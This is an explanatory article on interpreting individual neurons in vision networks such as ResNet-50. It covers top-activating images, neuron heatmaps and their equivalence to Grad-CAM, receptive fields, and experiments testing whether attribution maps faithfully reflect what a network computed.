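# Feature attacks and feature-level attribution: finding out which image attribute a vision neuron responds to

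## What a neuron in a vision network is and how people find out what it responds to

An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a photograph, for example as "cougar" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Between the pixels and the label, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Some rise whenever the photograph contains a particular thing, such as wires or floppy ears. A researcher who knows which number goes with which thing can partly explain how the network arrives at its labels.

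The practice of studying one neuron at a time comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at edges in a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the study of artificial neurons as a continuation of that work. Artificial neurons are easier to study in one respect, since an experimenter can read every number in the network and run as many images through it as computing resources allow, but the experimenter must still work out what those numbers represent.

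### One image through a ResNet-50

Much of the research on this question uses ResNet-50, a network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, along with several deeper and shallower versions. They trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is still a common test bed. For example, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) base their main results on it in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

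The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer is a convolution. It slides a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a new grid with high values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights. The first layer has 64 such patterns, each moved two pixels at a time, so it produces 64 grids of 112 by 112 cells.

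Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Each pattern in a later layer draws on all the grids below it, so it can pick out combinations, such as an edge in one place and a colour in another, and eventually whole parts of objects. The grids shrink to 56 cells a side, then 28, 14 and finally 7, while their number grows. The last convolutional layer produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells, called feature maps. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph about 32 pixels wide, although its value also depends on pixels well outside that patch. The network sets negative values to zero, so each cell holds zero or a positive number.

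Then the network averages each feature map. Writing $A_j(p,q)$ for the value of map $j$ in row $p$ and column $q$,

$$r_j = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{7}\sum_{q=1}^{7} A_j(p,q).$$

The 2,048 averages $r_1, \dots, r_{2048}$ are the neurons of the layer just before the class scores. From here on, "neuron" means one of these unless another layer is named. Averaging removes information about position. A map with 3.5 in any seven cells and zero in the other 42 gives a neuron value of 0.5, and so does a map with 0.5 everywhere.

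The last step is a weighted sum. The score of class $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{ij}\, r_j + b_i,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. As Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, put it, the prediction is the output of a linear classifier acting on these neurons. So this end of the network is easy to follow: if a neuron has the value 2 and its weight for "cougar" is 0.1, it adds 0.2 to the cougar score. What nobody can read from the formula is which property of the photograph made the neuron's value 2 in the first place.

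### Some terms

An attribute is something in an image that a person can name, such as wires, floppy ears or a green background. A feature is anything inside the network whose strength one can measure for a given image. A single neuron is a feature, and so is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons treated as one quantity, $v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2 + \dots$ for some fixed choice of weights $v$. (Usage varies a good deal between papers, and some use "feature" for the thing in the photograph.)

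The gradient of a neuron with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the neuron's value changes as that pixel value increases and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, and moving the image a small enough step in the gradient's direction raises the neuron's value.

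An attribution map shows how important each region of an image is to a chosen output of the network, either a class score or a single neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes attribution, which means finding the part of an example responsible for the network's response, from feature visualisation, which means generating new images that excite a feature.

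### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error on the training photographs small. With $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the error, or loss, on image $x$ with correct label $y$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Networks trained this way have a well-known defect: a change to the image too small for a person to notice can make the prediction arbitrarily wrong. Adversarial training is a remedy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum. In the version that limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, it reads

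$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that raises the current network's loss the most. The search takes several steps along the gradient of the loss and brings $\delta$ back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and training repeats both parts. A common limit for ImageNet networks is $\varepsilon = 3$. On pixel values that run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the whole image would move each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A network trained this way is called a robust network, and it loses some accuracy on unaltered photographs.

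### Collecting the images that excite a neuron most

The oldest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network, sort them by the neuron's value and look at the highest-ranked ones. Girshick and colleagues (2013) described an early version in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They scored about 10 million image regions with a single unit, removed near-duplicates and displayed the highest scorers. They did not average these into one picture, because that would have blurred together the different kinds of thing the unit responded to. Later researchers have mostly looked at whole photographs, customarily nine according to Nguyen and colleagues, though some use only five or six.

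The method needs no optimisation, and it shows how the neuron responds to the kind of image the network was built for. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that strongly activating photographs mostly helped participants match patterns to feature maps better than synthetic images did, across a broad range of layers. But people can do well at this task without knowing what makes the neuron respond. If water and sky nearly always appear together, a person who believes that a neuron responds to sky will pick the right photographs even when it responds to water.

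The main weakness of looking at a neuron's top images is that they usually have several attributes in common, and the viewer has to guess which one the neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be what excites the unit. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron whose top photographs all contain sky, water and ground. Looking further down the ranking does not help much. If water and sky rarely occur apart in the collection, a neuron for water and a neuron for sky would have nearly the same top photographs. The images that would tell them apart, such as water with no sky, may be missing from the collection or sit somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

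A short list can also mislead by showing only one of several things that excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer of a different network that responded to the faces of cats and foxes and to car bodies. A list of nine cat photographs would not show that this neuron also responds to cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated attributes are called polysemantic.

The images that score highest on a measurement tend to look coherent whatever is being measured. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) sorted images by random directions instead of single units and judged the results just as easy to interpret. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the units of AlexNet with random rotations of them and found significantly fewer matches with human-labelled concepts. In the experience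 of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons, which is consistent with both results. This gives some reason to study neurons one by one, but a coherent set of top images is still weak evidence that anyone has understood a neuron.

### Where and what

It helps to ask separately where in the image a neuron responds and what it responds to there. For the neuron whose images contain sky, water and ground, where it responds shows which of the three it responds to, because they lie in different parts of the photograph. Singla and colleagues overlaid the neuron's feature map on the images as a heatmap, which highlighted the ground.

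The attributes a neuron might respond to often occupy the same part of an image. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges. When they generated several images at once and penalised similarity between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it most supported this, since they included a spoon of similar texture and colour. An attribution map covering the dog's head would have shown the right place, but not whether the neuron responded to the fur, the eyes or the outline of the skull. Telling these apart requires varying them separately, which is the idea behind the feature attack. This method alters a photograph to increase the neuron's activation and then examines what changed.

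### Why the answer matters

A classifier can label an image correctly for a reason that will fail on other images. For example, if the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, grass and sand may be easier to learn than the animals. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines the usual terms: core attributes are always part of the object that defines the class, while spurious attributes are likely to occur with the object but aren't part of it, like the fingers in photographs of the class "band aid".

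In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported that a commercial system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed cows on a beach. They also trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19% of images wrong at the camera locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%. A gap remained, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation; lighting and equipment also differ between sites.

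In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the new background came from an image of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Classifiers trained on the paper's nine-class version of ImageNet needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. Changing the background reduced accuracy less in more accurate networks, which might suggest that reliance on backgrounds would fade over time.

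Image classifiers still depend on the background, though how much varies widely with the object and the background. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects onto eight kinds of background and compared each with plain grey. Averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on airplanes fell by 51 percentage points against buildings and by 4 against clouds, while accuracy on dogs hardly changed on any background. Roder and Schweighofer found that the problem also affects CLIP, a large general-purpose model trained on images with captions. On a set of birds pasted onto land or water, it got 60% right overall but only 31.5% in the worst combination of bird and background.

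Tests like these establish that backgrounds matter for some classes, but they only check suspicions someone already has, and nobody can test every object in every context. Examining neurons can suggest which contexts to test. For the class "drake", Singla and Feizi used neurons to mark core regions such as the bird's head and spurious ones such as the water, then added mild noise to one kind of region at a time. A standard ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on these images before the noise was added. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was in a spurious region, and by at most 4.6 when it was in a core region.

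All of this depends on naming the neuron's attribute correctly. Singla and colleagues looked for conditions under which a standard ResNet-50 failed, using neurons from a separate robust network as detectors. For photographs of purses, they found that the error rate rose from 31% to 42% when the value of neuron 1456 was below 0.3641. The photographs below that value accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. An engineer can't use this rule without knowing what the neuron responds to. Singla and colleagues concluded from a heatmap and a feature attack that it responded to the buckle, and suggested masking buckles in the training photographs so that the classifier would have to learn the rest of the purse. If the neuron responds instead to shiny metal, or to the strap that runs through the buckle, the engineer will mask the wrong thing.

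## How a neuron's heatmap is made and why it can stay ambiguous

A neuron's value is a single number for the whole photograph, but it comes from a feature map, a grid of 49 numbers that show roughly where the response was strong. A neuron heatmap shows this grid over the photograph. The reasoning comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They expected each unit in the last convolutional layer to respond to some visual pattern, so that its feature map would record where the pattern was present. To map whole classes, they multiplied every feature map by its weight for the class and added the results. They called the sum a class activation map. Singla and colleagues applied the idea to single neurons, which need no sum because each has only one feature map.

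### The recipe

Run the photograph through the network and keep the neuron's 7 by 7 feature map $A_j$. Rescale it so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1:

$$M_j(p,q) = \frac{A_j(p,q) - \min A_j}{\max A_j - \min A_j}.$$

The next step enlarges the grid 32 times in each direction, to 224 by 224, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. This gives the heatmap its smooth outlines, but the resulting 50,176 values contain no more information about the photograph than the original 49.

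The last step is to overlay the heatmap on the photograph. Singla and Feizi's published code colours the enlarged map on a scale from blue for 0 to red for 1, adds the resulting image to the photograph, and divides the sum by its largest value to keep it within the displayable range.

Suppose a map has the value 8.0 in two cells, 4.0 in four neighboring cells and zero in the other 43. The neuron's value is the mean, 32/49, or about 0.65. After rescaling, the cells hold 1, 0.5 and 0, and the photograph gets one red patch that fades into blue.

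### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map

Many papers make their attribution maps with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks in general. It takes any output $y$ that has a gradient and gives each feature map $k$ a weight, which is the average gradient of $y$ over the map's cells:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p,q)}.$$

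It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big).$$

Now let the output be a neuron, $y = r_j$. The neuron is the average of the 49 cells in its own map, so raising one of those cells by a small amount raises the neuron by 1/49 of that amount. The other 2,047 maps do not enter the average at all. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial A_k(p,q)} = \begin{cases} 1/49 & \text{if } k = j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

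The average of 49 copies of 1/49 is 1/49, so $\alpha_j = 1/49$ and every other weight is zero. No cell of $A_j$ is negative, so $L = A_j/49$. Rescaling $L$ to run from 0 to 1 removes the factor of 1/49 and gives exactly $M_j$. Selvaraju and colleagues also noted that rescaling removes a constant factor when they proved that Grad-CAM reproduces Zhou and colleagues' class maps in networks of this design.

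One common objection to Grad-CAM does not apply to an averaged neuron. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows that averaging the gradients can distort a map, because the gradients may differ in size or sign from cell to cell. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient. For an averaged neuron, the gradient is the same in every cell, so both methods give the same map.

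According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, other variants differ mainly in how they set the weights. Some of these differences disappear here too. Ablation-CAM removes feature maps and measures the effect on the output, and removing any map but the neuron's own has no effect. Score-CAM would give a different heatmap because it masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting output as that map's weight, so other neurons' maps can also get a weight.

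At this layer, each cell contributes its value divided by 49 to the neuron, so the heatmap shows the cells' relative contributions exactly. The open questions are how a cell relates to the pixels beneath it, which researchers have also tested directly, and what in those pixels the neuron responds to.

The derivation requires a convolutional network that averages its last feature maps. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, have no single counterpart to a feature map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to these transformers. Most of the papers did not fully explain how they had adapted it, even though the map can come from several places in a transformer and its meaning depends on which one is used.

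### Ground, sky or water

Singla and colleagues' heatmaps could single out ground from water and sky because the three occupy separate parts of the picture, each large enough to fill several grid cells. The red area also falls on the same thing from one photograph to the next, which helps. But the heatmaps only rule out attributes found elsewhere in the picture. The neuron could still be responding to the soil's colour, its texture or the flat surface, and the map would look much the same for all of them.

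### Four sources of ambiguity

Two attributes often share a region of the image. Singla and colleagues named one neuron "red fish" after looking at its visualisations, but a heatmap that covers the fish can't show whether the neuron responds to red things, to fish of any colour, or only to red fish. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem in bird classifiers. Heatmaps for different species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, so a viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part led to the decision. Attributes in a shared region can also belong to different objects, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it.

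Some attributes have no specific location in an image. If a neuron responds to the yellowish light of an indoor photograph, every part of the picture contributes, so there is no right patch to highlight. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on classifiers that detect AI-generated images, where the evidence is also spread over the image, as a statistical property of its texture. The paper does not extend that conclusion to attribution in general.

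Gender is a harder case, because a heatmap can highlight a sensible place without showing the attribute. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on biased search-engine photographs. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and they concluded that it had learned a gender stereotype. A face also shows age and expression, so the heatmaps alone could not establish this. They got better evidence by retraining the classifier on more balanced photographs, after which the heatmaps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes instead. These heatmaps were for class scores, but one for a single neuron would be just as ambiguous. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender and race, because neither heatmaps nor feature attacks can display them.

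The highlighted attribute may also change from image to image. A neuron's heatmap might cover a dog's ear in one photograph, a paw in the next and the back in a third. The neuron might respond to fur, which all three places share, to curved outlines, or to ears and paws separately. Singla and colleagues saw this with a monkey whose body, tail and face were highlighted in different photographs.

Singla and Feizi checked how common such changes are within a class. They took 160 neurons that crowd workers had judged spurious for some class and, for each neuron, selected the 65 photographs of that class with the highest values. Workers then compared the heatmaps of the top five of these photographs with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers answered that both sets highlighted the same attribute. This result supports Singla and Feizi's plan to mark the attribute automatically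 in many photographs of one class. It does not show that the attribute stays the same across classes, and workers can agree that two heatmaps both highlight water without knowing which property of the water activates the neuron.

Finally, the neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several attributes, so no single name would be correct. Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to describe neurons linked to a classifier's errors. Each practitioner inspected two sets of images, and four of them could not describe the neurons for one of their sets. One reason was that a neuron represented two or more things, such as sky and wires. Another participant thought that the network was using the same neurons for zebra patterns and spatulas. Those neurons might respond to a single attribute after all, since a slotted spatula has something like stripes,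 but a heatmap could not show whether they do. Researchers have methods for splitting a polysemantic neuron into simpler features, but these methods change what the heatmap is made for and do not make it sharper.

### What a sharper map could fix

A sharper map would help most when two objects overlap on the coarse grid but occupy different pixels, such as wires in front of an animal. Thin objects easily get lost on a coarse grid. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a program that outlines objects, some bicycles weren't highlighted, and they suspected that the maps' 14 by 14 resolution was the cause.

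A finer heatmap can't separate the colour of fur from its texture, because both are in the same pixels. It also can't give a location to indoor lighting or gender. If the highlights move around between photographs, a finer heatmap would help only if it revealed some small thing that all the highlighted places share, such as a twig that touches the ear in one photograph and the paw in another. If a neuron responds to both sky and wires, a finer heatmap could trace each more cleanly, but it would still be correct to highlight both.

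Getting a sharper map also has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet network so that its last grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, and retrained it. The error rate for naming an object and drawing a box around it fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the new network was slightly worse at naming. They attributed the original network's poorer boxes to its coarse grid, although they had also added a layer.

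Later methods don't change the network and instead use the finer grids of earlier layers. But those grids belong to other features, so these methods must estimate how much each feature matters to the neuron, and the map no longer matches the neuron exactly. In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM maps became progressively worse at locating objects when computed from earlier layers. Eshghi and colleagues found the trade-off still unresolved in 2026, because high-resolution methods recover fine detail but can also amplify noise, and a sharp map may be unfaithful to the network.

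### One cell depends on far more than its patch

The overlay places each cell on a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which suggests that the cell's value came from that patch. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this among the assumptions that class activation maps rely on. But any pixel in a cell's receptive field can affect its value, and in ResNet-50 the receptive field is much larger than the patch.

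Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. If layer $l$ has a window $k_l$ cells wide and moves it $s_l$ cells at a time, then along a single path through the network

$$\text{width} = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

A window in a late layer adds more pixels to the width than a window of the same size in an early layer, because each step in its grid spans many pixels. For ResNet-50 in the software library torchvision, the first convolution adds 6 pixels and the pooling step after it adds 4. The next four groups of layers add 24, 56, 176 and 160, which brings the width to 427. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) lists the same figure. Araujo and colleagues give 483 for a version that takes some of its larger steps in different layers. Both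 widths exceed the photograph's 224 pixels, so the central cell can depend on every pixel in the photograph.

Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the cell more because they reach it by more paths through the network. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve. Kim and colleagues measured the curve for the central cell of ResNet-50's last grid. They computed the cell's gradient with respect to each pixel, averaged over all the feature maps, kept the positive part and averaged it over many photographs of birds. The fitted curve had a standard deviation of about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. On a curve that wide, a 32-pixel patch at the centre accounts for only about 5% of the total influence within the photograph. Individual neurons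 may be more local than this average, but a boat could still account for much of the strength of a red patch over the plain water next to it.

The position of the patch is slightly off as well. Araujo and colleagues' formula puts the centres of the receptive fields in torchvision's ResNet-50 at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Ordinary enlargement puts the centres of the cells at about 16, 48, 80 and so on, half a cell too far right and down.

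*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes enlarging the grid with bell curves based on the receptive field instead of bilinear interpolation, and reports more accurate maps. The bell curves better represent the spread of a cell's influence, but they cannot show which pixels within that spread raised the cell's value. The ground example still works despite these problems because ground, water and sky each cover a large area. A buckle or a dog collar may be smaller than a single cell, so a heatmap gives much weaker evidence about which small object is responsible.

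### Rescaling hides how strong the response was

Dividing every cell of the earlier map by 20 lowers its peak from 8.0 to 0.4 and the neuron's value from 0.65 to 0.03. The heatmap does not change, because rescaling divides each map by its own range.

Rescaling has the opposite effect on a map with little variation, where it exaggerates small differences. If all the cells lie between 3.0 and 3.2, the neuron responds almost equally everywhere, but the rescaled map still runs from blue to red. An attribute that fills the whole photograph, such as a green background, can then look as if it were in one corner. Adding the map to the photograph as an overlay changes the colours again, so the same red looks pale over snow and dark over shadow.

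This matters more for photographs further down the ranking than for a neuron's top photographs, where every response is strong. Singla and colleagues, for example, sampled misclassified purses with a low value of the buckle neuron and saw no buckle in them. The heatmap for such a photograph still has a red patch unless the neuron's map is completely flat, and a viewer who expects a buckle may mistake the patch for one. Some of the practitioners they interviewed wanted more than five examples and had trouble relating a neuron's visualisations to its value, probably partly because the heatmaps all peak at the same red.

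The lost scale also affects experiments that use the maps as masks. Singla and Feizi multiplied their noise by the rescaled map, so a photograph with a faint response received as much noise at the map's peak as one with a strong response. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the original scale for a test in which a map could reject a class that the classifier had wrongly predicted. They compared the map's largest value with a threshold to decide whether the object was present. For a single neuron, the simplest precaution is to print the neuron's value and the map's peak beside each heatmap, or to divide all the neuron's maps by one shared maximum.

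## Evidence that attribution maps can mislead

An attribution map can be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what the network computed. A faithful map can also mislead if the viewer reads too much into it, for example by taking a heatmap that covers a fish as proof that the neuron responds to fish. The ambiguities of neuron heatmaps mostly lead to this second kind of error, but most experiments have tested faithfulness, and nearly all of those used maps for class scores.

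### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a map explains a particular network, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the class scores down to the first layer. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

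The simplest map they tested was the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backprop computes the same gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the image, which makes the map cleaner. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the pixel values.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even when no trained weights were left, so they cannot help find faults in what a network has learned. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, became scrambled almost at once. Grad-CAM's result depended on the measure, because its maps stayed about as close to the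 originals as Guided Backprop's did on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

A second test shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images and chance accuracy on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken its map for a sensible explanation.

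Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any network, and used a one-layer network to show where the resemblance may come from. This network applies one 3 by 3 convolution with weights $w$ to a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of the sum with respect to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

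$$\sum_{m,n\in\{-1,0,1\}} w_{mn}\,a_{i+m,\,j+n},$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and some are 0, and the gradient changes from pixel to pixel. The map therefore traces edges even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues thought that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it. Integrated Gradients has an additional reason to resemble the image, because it multiplies by the pixel values. A white digit on a black background shows through whatever the gradients are.

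### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one might both highlight it. In causal terms, the choice of task influences both the trained network and the images used to test it. They proposed averaging over tasks:

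$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each image paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another group, and only the first photograph determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. Guided Backprop therefore depends on the weights in some tasks, but the original result still holds for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

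Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures change. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produces random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, and this may be part of the reason they do well.

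Randomising the upper layers also changes less than one might expect. If one group of features is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one when the next layer's weights are random. Regions that were strongly active before randomisation therefore tend to remain important afterwards, and a faithful map should show this. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, and in such a case the map should stay similar too.

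In a different test, they replaced the 30 patches that each map rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop was better at finding patches that mattered than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Both findings about Guided Backprop can be right, because the outline of the main object probably matters to almost any classifier. A method that traces this outline can therefore do well on the test while revealing little about the particular network.

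Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should respond to a change in the weights, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the response. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports using the test to check whether a map responds at all, since every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new transformer and reports that they change considerably.

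### Photographs in which the important region is known

Another way to test a map is to control what the network can learn from, so that researchers know in advance what the map should highlight. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced a dataset and networks for this purpose and found that certain methods tended to highlight unimportant features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argued that this kind of benchmark could penalise correct maps. If both the object and the background predict the label, a network may use either, and nobody knows which one the map should highlight.

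They solved this by assigning labels at random, so that the original content of a photograph could not predict its label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species at a time and gave each photograph one of two labels. They then altered only the photographs with one of the labels, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring a region, or changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would label only about half of new photographs correctly. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so these must have relied almost entirely on the alteration.

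With $s_i$ for the value a map gives to pixel $i$, the score was the share of the map inside the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}.$$

The share of attribution that falls inside the altered region should be close to 100%. None of the five methods, which included the gradient and Grad-CAM, achieved that consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions. It averaged 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a map of random values would have scored.

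The maps were often worse at showing a missing watermark than a present one. A network can recognise one class by the watermark and the other by its absence. For the second class, a good map would highlight the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other class if there is none. Methods that hide parts of the image have a further difficulty, because covering a watermark is easier than creating one.

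The share of the map inside the altered region should have risen with the network's accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, although people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the labels agree with the species with probability $r$, so that the birds again helped to predict the labels. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit among contributors, assigns the altered region at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, or 80% when $r$ is 0.7. Many maps gave it less, including some from SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

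The score counts all values outside the region, so a blurry map loses points even if it is centred correctly, as does a map that highlights the wrong thing. Some of Grad-CAM's shortfall could therefore come from its coarse grid. *AttributionLab* (2023) controls the conditions more tightly by using an entirely synthetic setting, although its results may be harder to apply to photographs. Zhou and colleagues recommended training a network that is certain to use a known artefact, and checking that the chosen method finds the artefact before using the method on the real network.

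### Spurious signals nobody has pointed out

An engineer usually doesn't know which artefact to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

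The maps mostly found the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The table gives the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Task | Gradient, network relies on tag | Gradient, network ignores tag | Guided Backprop, network relies on tag | Guided Backprop, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
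| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient map looked slightly more like a tag detector's map when the network wasn't using the tag than when it was. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

A map can't highlight the tag in images that don't contain it. The maps of the two kinds of network did differ on such images, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop. But an engineer without a clean copy of the network can't make that comparison.

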